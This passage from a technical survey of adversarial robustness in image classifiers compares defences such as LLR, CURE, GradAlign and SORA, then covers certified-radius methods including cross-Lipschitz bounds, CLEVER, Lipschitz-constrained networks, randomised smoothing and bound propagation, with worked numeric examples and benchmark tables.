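| PGD adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack and third under the very strong one, dropping 8.0 points between them, compared with 3.1 for LLR. Qin and colleagues suggest that LLR drops less because its loss surface is closer to linear, so a weak attack already finds nearly the worst perturbation.

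The evidence for this explanation is mixed. TRADES has no explicit penalty on nonlinearity, yet it loses only 2.2 points. Most of adversarial training's drop, 5.2 points, appears only when the attack targets every class. That drop need not come from nonlinearity, because an attack on the margin can target the wrong class even when all the logits are linear, as in the earlier three-class example.

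LLR trains faster when it needs fewer search steps. The CIFAR-10 network in the table used ten, which saves little time over ordinary adversarial training. With two steps and only the $\gamma$ penalty, LLR reached a robust accuracy of 44.50%, while two-step adversarial training in the same setting gave 0%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% under the strong attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. On 128 TPU cores, LLR trained in 7 hours and adversarial training in 36. At 16/255, both methods had a robust accuracy of about 6%, and LLR had a lower clean accuracy, 51.2% compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

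### Curvature regularisation

*Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) observed that adversarial training makes the loss less curved around the data, and introduced CURE to try to produce the same effect directly. The full Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, far too many to compute at every training step. Curvature is usually highest along the loss gradient, so it makes sense to measure it there instead.

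Measuring curvature in one direction takes only two gradients. For a short displacement $\delta$,

$$\nabla L(x+\delta)-\nabla L(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss. CURE uses the FGSM point for its measurement, so it needs no iterative search, whereas LLR looks for the perturbation with the largest error. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, this cheaper penalty gave 5.7 points less robust accuracy than LLR under the very strong attack.

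### GradAlign

GradAlign keeps FGSM training and adds a penalty on the angle between two gradients:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniform noise within the budget. Unlike CURE and the gradient penalties, it ignores the lengths of the gradients. A linear two-class classifier has a perfect alignment of 1 however steep it is, and this includes the logistic regression that FGSM drove to a 99% error rate. GradAlign therefore does not make a network robust by itself. It keeps FGSM's direction useful, and the training on FGSM images provides the robustness.

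Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation. But the resulting networks had the same clean accuracy as networks trained with ten-step PGD, and training did not collapse even after 200 epochs. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse either, so the penalty was unnecessary there.

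The collapse can be harder to prevent on other data. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1.0 on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images, and the best network had 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

Another penalty, ELLE, avoids double backpropagation by using only loss values. It draws two random points in the allowed set and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the other two. Teymourian and colleagues found it worked on PathMNIST, but took twice as long as their own method and used three times as much memory. On some larger networks, the penalty grew until it overflowed and training failed.

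### SORA and the length of the step

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, changes the length of the attack's step rather than the training loss. It uses the attack's gradient $v$ and the gradient $v'$ at the perturbed image, the same two gradients used in the previous section's warning measure.

Teymourian and colleagues call that measure, the cosine between $v$ and $v'$, PertAlign. For a short step of size $\alpha$ in the direction $p=\operatorname{sign}(v)$, the second gradient is approximately $v+\alpha Hp$. Only the part of $Hp$ perpendicular to $v$ turns the gradient, and it does so by an angle of about $\alpha\|(Hp)_\perp\|_2/\|v\|_2$. Since $1-\cos\theta\approx\theta^2/2$ for small angles,

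$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|v\|_2^2}.$$

The cosine can warn of a collapse, but the best step length depends on how the slope changes in the direction of travel. Along $p$, the quadratic approximation to the loss is

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\|v\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^\top Hp.$$

If $p^\top Hp$ is negative, the loss rises to a peak at $\alpha^*=-\|v\|_1/(p^\top Hp)$ and then falls. The slope at the end of the measured step, $\langle p,v'\rangle$, is approximately $\|v\|_1+\alpha\,p^\top Hp$. Substituting for the curvature gives

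$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{\langle p,v'\rangle}{\|v\|_1}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the final slope divided by the initial one. In the previous section's example, where the loss rises and returns to its starting value over a full FGSM step, the final slope is the negative of the initial one, so $r=-1$ and $\alpha^*=\alpha/2$, the halfway point where the loss peaks. If $r$ is 1 or more, the slope has not fallen, and SORA takes the largest step it allows.

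The implementation departs from this derivation by replacing the numerator $\alpha$ with a constant, 0.02, and using a running average of $r$ from earlier batches. The largest step is $2\epsilon$, and each coordinate moves by a random fraction of the chosen step. SORA starts from random noise and clips the result only to valid pixel values, so a training perturbation can reach three times the budget.

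At 8/255, these settings shorten the step only when the average $r$ falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this happened in just a few early batches, so SORA was in effect FGSM with a random start and random step lengths. The rule mattered much more on PathMNIST, where the step kept changing. Without the rule, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs, and the number of forward and backward passes per training batch.

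| Training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.42% | 2 / 2 |
| FGSM with random start | 42.48% | 1.03% | 2 / 2 |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 0.77% | 3 / 2 |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 34.60% | 3 / 2 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 1.90% | 2 / 2 |
| SORA | 43.83% | 35.54% | 2 / 2 |
| PGD, two steps | 42.30% | 40.84% | 3 / 3 |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.15% | 50.70% | 11 / 11 |

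GradAlign is slower than its number of passes suggests, because a backward pass through a gradient takes longer than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a random start was enough to prevent a collapse in these runs, and GradAlign did no better.

SORA's main advantage is that one group of settings worked on both datasets. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD was five points more robust with one extra forward and backward pass, and ten-step PGD was 15 points more robust. Part of the gap with ten-step PGD reflects a tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy, since SORA's clean accuracy was 84.88% and ten-step PGD's was 77.62%. Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step training may be better when computation is not a major concern.

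### Searches and averages can miss the worst corner

A search for $\gamma$ gives only a lower bound on it, just as an attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss, so substituting the value found into the two-term inequality does not produce a valid upper bound on the loss. The search can also fail for the same reason as PGD. In the original two-input network, the gap and its gradient are both zero wherever the ReLU unit is off. About 65% of random starts lie in that region, and a search from any of them returns $\gamma = 0$, although the true value is 2.0.

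Qin and colleagues' results suggest that a weak search can undermine training too. When they trained with one search step, the network classified 93.03% of clean images correctly but only 1.60% under the very strong attack.

Another weakness of gradient alignment is that it averages over random points instead of looking for the worst one. In the two-input network, the gradient at a random point equals the clean gradient about 65% of the time. Otherwise the cosine between them is 0.61, so the average alignment is about 0.87. That is slightly above the 0.85 of the untrained ResNet-18 on which FGSM training at first worked well. Yet in the two-input network, FGSM misses the worst corner, where the class changes.

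Averaging over images can also hide failures. For example, the average $\gamma$ is 0.1 if $\gamma$ is 10 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest.

All these measurements fail on the version of the network with 3,072 inputs. Uniform random noise almost never switches the unit on, so the search for $\gamma$ returns zero, gradient alignment is 1 and ELLE's penalty is zero. A plain FGSM step also leaves the unit off, so CURE's two gradients are identical and PertAlign is 1. The margin's true $\gamma$ is still 2.0, and raising every coordinate by 0.17 still changes the class.

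These penalties can make training faster and more reliable, but they do not certify anything about the resulting network. A certificate requires an upper bound on the gradient, or on its change, that holds at every point in the allowed set, including those that no search has visited.

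## Guaranteed radii from Lipschitz and curvature bounds

In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko proved a theorem that gives a certified radius from an upper bound on the gradient throughout a ball around the input.

### The local cross-Lipschitz theorem

As before, $g_j = f_c - f_j$ is the lead of the predicted class over rival $j$. Suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ lets the rival catch up, so that $g_j(x+\delta) \le 0$. The lead has then fallen by at least $g_j(x)$, and the path integral of its gradient must account for that fall:

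$$g_j(x) \le -\int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle\,dt.$$

By Hölder's inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the norm of one times the dual norm of the other. Applying this at every point of the path gives

$$g_j(x) \le \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_q\,dt.$$

The integral still depends on the unknown $\delta$. To remove it, choose a radius $R$ and consider only perturbations of size at most $R$. The whole path then lies in the ball of radius $R$ around $x$, so the integral is at most the largest gradient norm in that ball,

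$$L_j(R) = \max_{\|y-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q.$$

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of movement in its input. $L_j(R)$ is called the local cross-Lipschitz constant because it covers only the ball ("local") and concerns the difference between two logits ("cross").

Any perturbation in the ball that lets rival $j$ catch up therefore has size at least $g_j(x)/L_j(R)$. The argument places no limit on gradients outside the ball, so the guarantee cannot exceed $R$. Taking the worst rival, and then the best choice of $R$, gives the theorem:

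$$r(x) \ge \max_{R>0}\; \min\Big\{\min_{j\neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\; R\Big\}.$$

A larger $R$ raises the cap but can only increase $L_j(R)$, which lowers the ratio. The best $R$ is where the cap equals the ratio, and a binary search finds it.

In the original two-input network, the dual norm of the gradient is 0.6 where the ReLU unit is off and 8.4 where it is on. A maximum-norm ball with $R$ below 0.05 contains only points where the unit is off, but the cap then keeps the guarantee below 0.05. Any larger ball includes points where the unit is on, so the ratio is 1/8.4. The certified radius is therefore about 0.119, while the true radius is 1/6, or about 0.167.

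The linear estimate of the radius has the same numerator, but its denominator is the gradient norm at $x$ alone. Since $x$ lies in the ball, $L_j(R)$ is at least as large as that norm, so the certified radius cannot exceed the linear estimate. The two are equal for a linear classifier. In the example, the certified radius is 0.119 and the linear estimate is 1.67, and the true radius lies between them.

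The theorem certifies a radius smaller than the true one because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the entire path. A point at distance $s$ from $x$ has a gradient norm of at most $L_j(s)$, so a perturbation of size $r$ can lower the lead by at most $\int_0^r L_j(s)\,ds$. In the example, solving $0.6 \times 0.05 + 8.4\,(r-0.05) = 1$ gives a certified radius of 0.165. This refinement requires a gradient bound at every distance instead of just one.

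The proof assumes continuous gradients, but the extension to ReLU networks by Weng and colleagues covers the example.

### Tests on one hidden layer

Computing $L_j(R)$ exactly would require finding the steepest point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound instead, using the 2-norm and the softplus activation. The squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of hidden units,

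$$\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m} \beta_{rm}\, \sigma'(\langle u_r, y\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle u_m, y\rangle),$$

where $u_r$ holds the input weights of unit $r$, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation, and $\beta_{rm}$ depends only on the weights. Within the ball, the input to unit $r$ can move by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$, which limits the slope from both sides. For pairs with positive $\beta_{rm}$ the bound uses the two highest possible slopes, and for pairs with negative $\beta_{rm}$ the two lowest. The result is valid but pessimistic, because the same unit can take its highest slope in one pair and its lowest in another, which no single input could produce.

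A global constant is easier to compute. It is the 2-norm of the difference between the two classes' output weights, multiplied by the largest singular value of the input weights. It bounds the slope everywhere, so it needs to be computed only once for all images. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the radii from the global and local constants on networks with 1,024 hidden units. The table gives the global radius as a fraction of the local radius, averaged over test images.

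| Regularisation in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local constant always gave the larger radius, by a factor of almost eight for dropout on CIFAR-10. Hein and Andriushchenko expected such a gap, because a good classifier should be nearly flat around each image and change quickly only between classes. A global constant reflects those sharp transitions even for images far from them.

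The gain in guaranteed radii from the cross-Lipschitz penalty was clear on MNIST but not significant on CIFAR-10.

The method did not extend to deep networks in practice. With more layers, computing the bound requires treating almost every path from input to output separately, and three layers of 1,024 units contain about a billion paths. For a 32-layer residual network, Hein and Andriushchenko could report attack results but no lower bound. Their attack needed perturbations two to three times larger with the penalty than with weight decay or dropout.

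### Radii from curvature

A limit on curvature can replace the limit on the gradient. Let $b$ be the 2-norm of the gradient of $g_j$ at $x$, and suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds $K$ in absolute value. The linear part of the change can lower the lead by at most $br$ for a perturbation of 2-norm $r$, and the error of the linear estimate is at most $Kr^2/2$. The rival cannot catch up until these two amounts together equal the lead:

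$$g_j = br + \frac{K}{2}r^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2Kg_j}}{K}.$$

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove a version for general norms in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. If the bound $K$ holds only within a ball of radius $R$, the guaranteed radius is again capped at $R$.

For a lead of 1, a gradient norm of 0.5 and $K = 8$, the certified radius is 0.44. The linear estimate is 1/0.5 = 2.0, more than four times as large. As $K$ shrinks to zero, the certified radius approaches the linear estimate.

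The same equation follows from the refined version of the gradient theorem. If the curvature is at most $K$, the gradient norm at distance $s$ is at most $b + Ks$, and integrating this from 0 to $r$ gives $br + Kr^2/2$. The original theorem would use the gradient bound at the edge of the ball for the whole path and certify a radius of only 0.32.

Curvature certificates need smooth activations. A ReLU network has no finite curvature bound $K$ because its gradient jumps at the region borders. Softplus makes $K$ finite, but in the two-input network $K = 2\beta$, so it grows with the sharpness $\beta$. The formula certifies a 2-norm radius of 0.217 at $\beta = 10$, close to the true 0.228, but only 0.097 at $\beta = 100$, where the true radius is 0.235. The gradient theorem certifies 0.168 for the ReLU version, so it is the better choice when the activation bends sharply.

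Singla and Feizi, whose Hessian formula yields curvature limits valid for every input, use convex optimisation to compute the radius. The idea is to minimise

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\, g_j(x+\delta)$$

over all perturbations, for some positive $\lambda$. At the nearest point where the rival catches up, the second term is zero and the first is half the squared distance. The minimum $m$ can therefore be no larger than that, and $\sqrt{2m}$ is a certified distance whenever $m$ is positive. If the Hessian's eigenvalues never fall below $-k$, the problem is convex for every $\lambda$ up to $1/k$, so ordinary gradient descent can find the true minimum. If the minimising perturbation also happens to lie on the boundary between the two classes, the certified distance is exact.

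This happens in the two-input network with $\beta = 10$, where the optimisation returns the true radius, 0.228, compared with 0.217 from the quadratic formula. With $\beta = 100$, the convexity condition restricts $\lambda$ too much, and the certified radius is 0.100. Singla and Feizi also penalise their curvature bound during training. In deep networks the bound contains products of weight norms from many layers, so without the penalty it can easily become too large to be useful.

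### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

In 2018, these bounds could not be computed for large image networks. Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant instead, using a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For each rival class, the method draws batches of random points in a ball around the image, computes the gradient norm of $g_j$ at each point, and keeps the largest norm from each batch. The experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 gradients per image and rival class.

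The largest sampled norm is at most the true maximum, so using it directly would overestimate the radius. CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples has a limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, takes its upper end as the estimate of $L_j(R)$, and divides the lead by that estimate. Statistical tests rejected the fit for only a small share of the images.

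Weng and colleagues compared the scores with perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations that change the class. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average 2-norm score was 0.072 and the attack's average perturbation was 0.195, as expected if the score is a lower bound and the attack gives an upper bound. But for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the 2-norm score exceeded the size of a successful perturbation on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, so it cannot be a lower bound on the radius for those images. This happened on at most 4% of images for two other ImageNet networks.

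Sampling can overestimate the radius, as it does for the enlarged two-input network with 3,072 inputs. Random points in a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.3 almost never switch the unit on, so every sampled gradient has a norm of 0.6 and the score is 0.3, the highest possible for that ball, although the true radius is 0.167. The result also depends on the size of the ball. With $R = 5$, as in the experiments, about a sixth of the samples would switch the unit on and reveal the slope of 8.4.

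### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. With 255 steps per unit, the staircase only rounds the image to 8-bit precision, so the network stays about as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so CLEVER would sample only zero gradients and treat the network as constant.

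CLEVER's theory assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a short, steep ramp. The function then satisfies the assumption, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as desired. He also pointed out that rounding in a computer can accidentally produce zero gradients, for instance when a sigmoid unit saturates. CLEVER doesn't detect when this happens, so a high score may mean either that the network is robust or that the estimate failed.

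In their reply, Weng and colleagues argued that CLEVER is for users who know how the network processes its input. These users would know about the staircase and could apply BPDA, replacing the staircase with the identity in the backward pass. Weng and colleagues also noted that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy loss.

In a test on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet, two input transformations that mask gradients did not inflate the scores when BPDA was used. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when the image was reduced to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

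The reply covers only masking that the evaluator knows about and can replace with something smoother, not unnoticed masking such as the kind Boytsov and colleagues later found in a fully differentiable network. The estimate is also still not a bound, since the scores were too high on up to a quarter of the images even for Inception-v3, a network with no defence.

The same paper also estimated the curvature limit $K$ by sampling, which gives a second-order score. On a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh activations, this score averaged 0.026 for the runner-up class, compared with 0.024 for the original score. For a random target class, the averages were 0.036 and 0.049 respectively. Both scores are estimates and share the same weakness.

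### Networks built with a known constant

Computing a trained network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. The alternative is to build the network so that its constant is known from the start. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on this approach.

Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed, so a network has a constant of at most 1 if each of its layers does. In the 2-norm, the constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, and ReLU has a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues note that some of the literature gives the sigmoid function a constant of 1, when the correct value is 1/4. Because errors in these constants also multiply, this mistake alone would make every certified radius 64 times too small in a network with three sigmoid layers.

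If all the logits together have a constant $L$ in the 2-norm, the difference between two of them has a constant of at most $\sqrt2 L$, because the vector that subtracts one logit from another has length $\sqrt2$. The certified radius is therefore

$$\frac{g(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This is Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem with one constant for the whole input space, so the cap $R$ is no longer needed. The certificate requires only the margin from a single forward pass, without gradients or search.

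Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of just 0.34 on the same image, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

Multiplying the constants of separate layers can still give a poor result. Suppose that one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. The product is exact if every layer preserves lengths, as an orthogonal matrix does. This is why most designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights, and there are three main ways to obtain them:

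- Add a training penalty on the difference between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but the constant may be slightly above 1.
- Compute the weights from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$.
- Start from orthogonal weights and make every training step a rotation, so that they remain orthogonal.

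The third method made much larger networks practical. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, approximate each rotation with a few matrix multiplications and remove the accumulated error once per epoch. The approximation is accurate because the steps in large networks are small. Their network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves lengths only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest version has two billion parameters.

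Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, do not fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their slope is unbounded. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Even with a known Lipschitz constant, the radii are large only if training produces large margins. When the constant is 1, training cannot enlarge the margins by scaling up the logits. One common loss penalises every image whose margin is below $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, the margin needed to certify the budget $\epsilon$. Another subtracts a fixed amount from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy.

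For two classes, this restriction need not reduce accuracy in principle, even though it rules out sharp transitions and Hein and Andriushchenko argue against global constants. Replacing the classifier's score with the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, leaves the predictions unchanged. The new score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value is exactly the robust radius. The difficulty is finding such a function by training. So far, proofs that constrained networks can approximate every function with the same Lipschitz constant cover only networks with a single output.

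Averaging over noise can also give an ordinary network a known constant. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and chooses the class that wins most often. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under the noise, the certified 2-norm radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this formula is another Lipschitz certificate, because $\Psi^{-1}$ of each smoothed probability has a constant of $1/\sigma$ whatever the original network. The probabilities themselves have to come from sampling. As Hu and colleagues point out, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image and leaves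 a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of a false certificate.

### Errors in the software

A bug in the program that computes a certificate can make the certificate wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying such networks. The check found errors in the reference implementation that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but some of these certificates were false, because more images had adversarial examples within that radius than the program left uncertified.

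The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Taking the largest of CLEVER's sampled gradients errs in the same direction. Other methods avoid this problem by approaching the value from above. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

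### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on the share that are truly robust, unlike robust accuracy under an attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Hu and colleagues' January 2026 comparison. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. All budgets are in the 2-norm. Some networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

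| Network | Generated images | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At 108/255, the generated images added 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy, while switching from BRONet to LipNeXt added about one point. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Among networks trained without generated images, AOL, from 2022, still had the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, but it classified only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly.

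On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a budget of 36/255, with 57.0% accuracy on unperturbed images. BRONet reached 40.7% using generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. At a budget of 1, which is more common in work on randomised smoothing, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 41.0% for this model.

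These guarantees are much weaker in the maximum norm. On CIFAR-10, a 2-norm radius of 108/255 guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only about 2/255, and the usual budget of 8/255 would require a 2-norm radius four times as large. For a 224×224 colour image, a 2-norm radius of 1 guarantees less than a single 8-bit step in the maximum norm. Certificates for maximum-norm budgets therefore usually rely on bounds computed layer by layer for each image.

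## Bound propagation and exact verification

Bound propagation keeps more detail about a network than a Lipschitz certificate, which reduces the network to its steepest possible slope. It goes through the network one layer at a time, bounding each unit's output over the allowed set of inputs, and ends with a lower bound on the margin. It never uses the gradient at the clean input, and it works directly with maximum-norm budgets, for which Lipschitz networks give weak radii.

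### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $k$ lie within $\rho$ of a centre $\mu$, coordinate by coordinate, then its outputs lie within $|W|\rho$ of $W\mu + k$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Applying a ReLU to both bounds gives the bounds on its output. The calculation takes about as long as two forward passes.

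The two-input network has the margin $1 - 0.5a + 0.1b - 4\max(0, a+b-0.1)$. If each input can move by up to $r$, the ReLU unit receives at most $2r-0.1$. For $r$ above 0.05, taking the worst value of each term separately gives

$$g \ge 1 - 0.5r - 0.1r - 4(2r-0.1) = 1.4 - 8.6r.$$

This bound is positive up to $r = 0.163$, so intervals certify almost the true radius of 1/6, compared with 0.119 from the cross-Lipschitz theorem. The interval radius is slightly too small because the bound uses $b=-r$ in the term $0.1b$ and $b=r$ inside the ReLU unit, and no input has both values.

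In a deep network, this loss can compound. Suppose that one layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next recovers $a$ and $b$ by taking half the sum and half the difference of these values. The intervals for $a+b$ and $a-b$ are twice as wide as those for $a$ and $b$, and the next layer does not narrow them. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals for $a$ and $b$ are 1,024 times too wide.

Interval bounds can be loose for a general network, but training can tighten them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks on the worst-case loss that the intervals allow. With a suitable loss and training schedule, the weights adapted until the bound was tight. Unlike the loss used in adversarial training, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees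 robustness.

### Lines that enclose the network

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU unit's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$, two straight lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at $l$ and $u$. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. Units that are always on or always off over the allowed set need no approximation.

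To bound the margin from below, start at the output, where the margin over one rival is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Replace each undecided unit by its upper line if its coefficient is negative, and by its lower line if it is positive. The result is a linear function of the layer before. Repeating this back to the input gives a constant $m$ and a vector $A$ with

$$g(x+\delta) \ge m + \langle A, \delta\rangle \quad\text{for every allowed } \delta,$$

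so the margin is at least $m - \epsilon\|A\|_q$. The linear estimate uses the same dual-norm formula, with the clean margin and gradient in place of $m$ and $A$. The difference is that the linear estimate comes from a function that only touches the network at $x$ and may lie above it elsewhere. The relaxed function lies on or below the network at every point of the allowed set.

With a budget of 0.3, the unit in the two-input network receives a value between −0.7 and 0.5. The chord over this interval gives the lower bound $g \ge -2.17a - 1.57b$.

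| Point $(a,b)$ | Linear estimate | Enclosing bound | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.82 | −0.18 | 0.82 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.88 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 1.18 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

As before, the linear estimate misses the only misclassification. The enclosing bound is too low by 1 at three points, including the clean input, but its lowest value equals the true minimum. For any $r$ above about 0.053, that lowest value is $1.4 - 8.4r$, which reaches zero at $r = 1/6$. The relaxation gives the exact minimum here because it combines both effects of $b$ before minimizing over the inputs.

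The calculation is the same for the version with 3,072 inputs, because the average over each half of the image also ranges from $-r$ to $r$. Attacks and sampled measures of nonlinearity all failed on that network, but neither intervals nor the relaxation certifies it beyond 1/6.

The lower line matters when a unit raises the margin. Take the network

$$g(a,b) = 0.5 - 2(a+b) + 4\max(0,\;a+b-0.1)$$

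with a budget of 0.2. Its lowest margin is 0.3, wherever $a+b=0.1$. The relaxation gives −0.3 with $\alpha=0$, −0.7 with $\alpha=1$, and the exact 0.3 with $\alpha=0.5$.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the bounding lines separately for each unit and also handles curved activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent on the final bound to improve the slopes. Because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, stopping this optimisation early gives a weaker certificate that is still correct.

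### Why exact answers are hard

An image that a relaxation fails to certify may or may not be robust. An exact method must determine which is true over the whole ball, whereas ExactLine analyzes only one line. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and asks for an assignment that makes at least one of the three true in every clause. Let each variable be an input that equals 0 or 1, so that its negation is $1-x$. For a clause with entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, a single ReLU unit is enough to compute

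$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3\big),$$

which is 1 if any entry is 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding these values over $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, but one more ReLU unit per variable can rule those out. The function $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it is enough to require that it be zero. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network reaches the output $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

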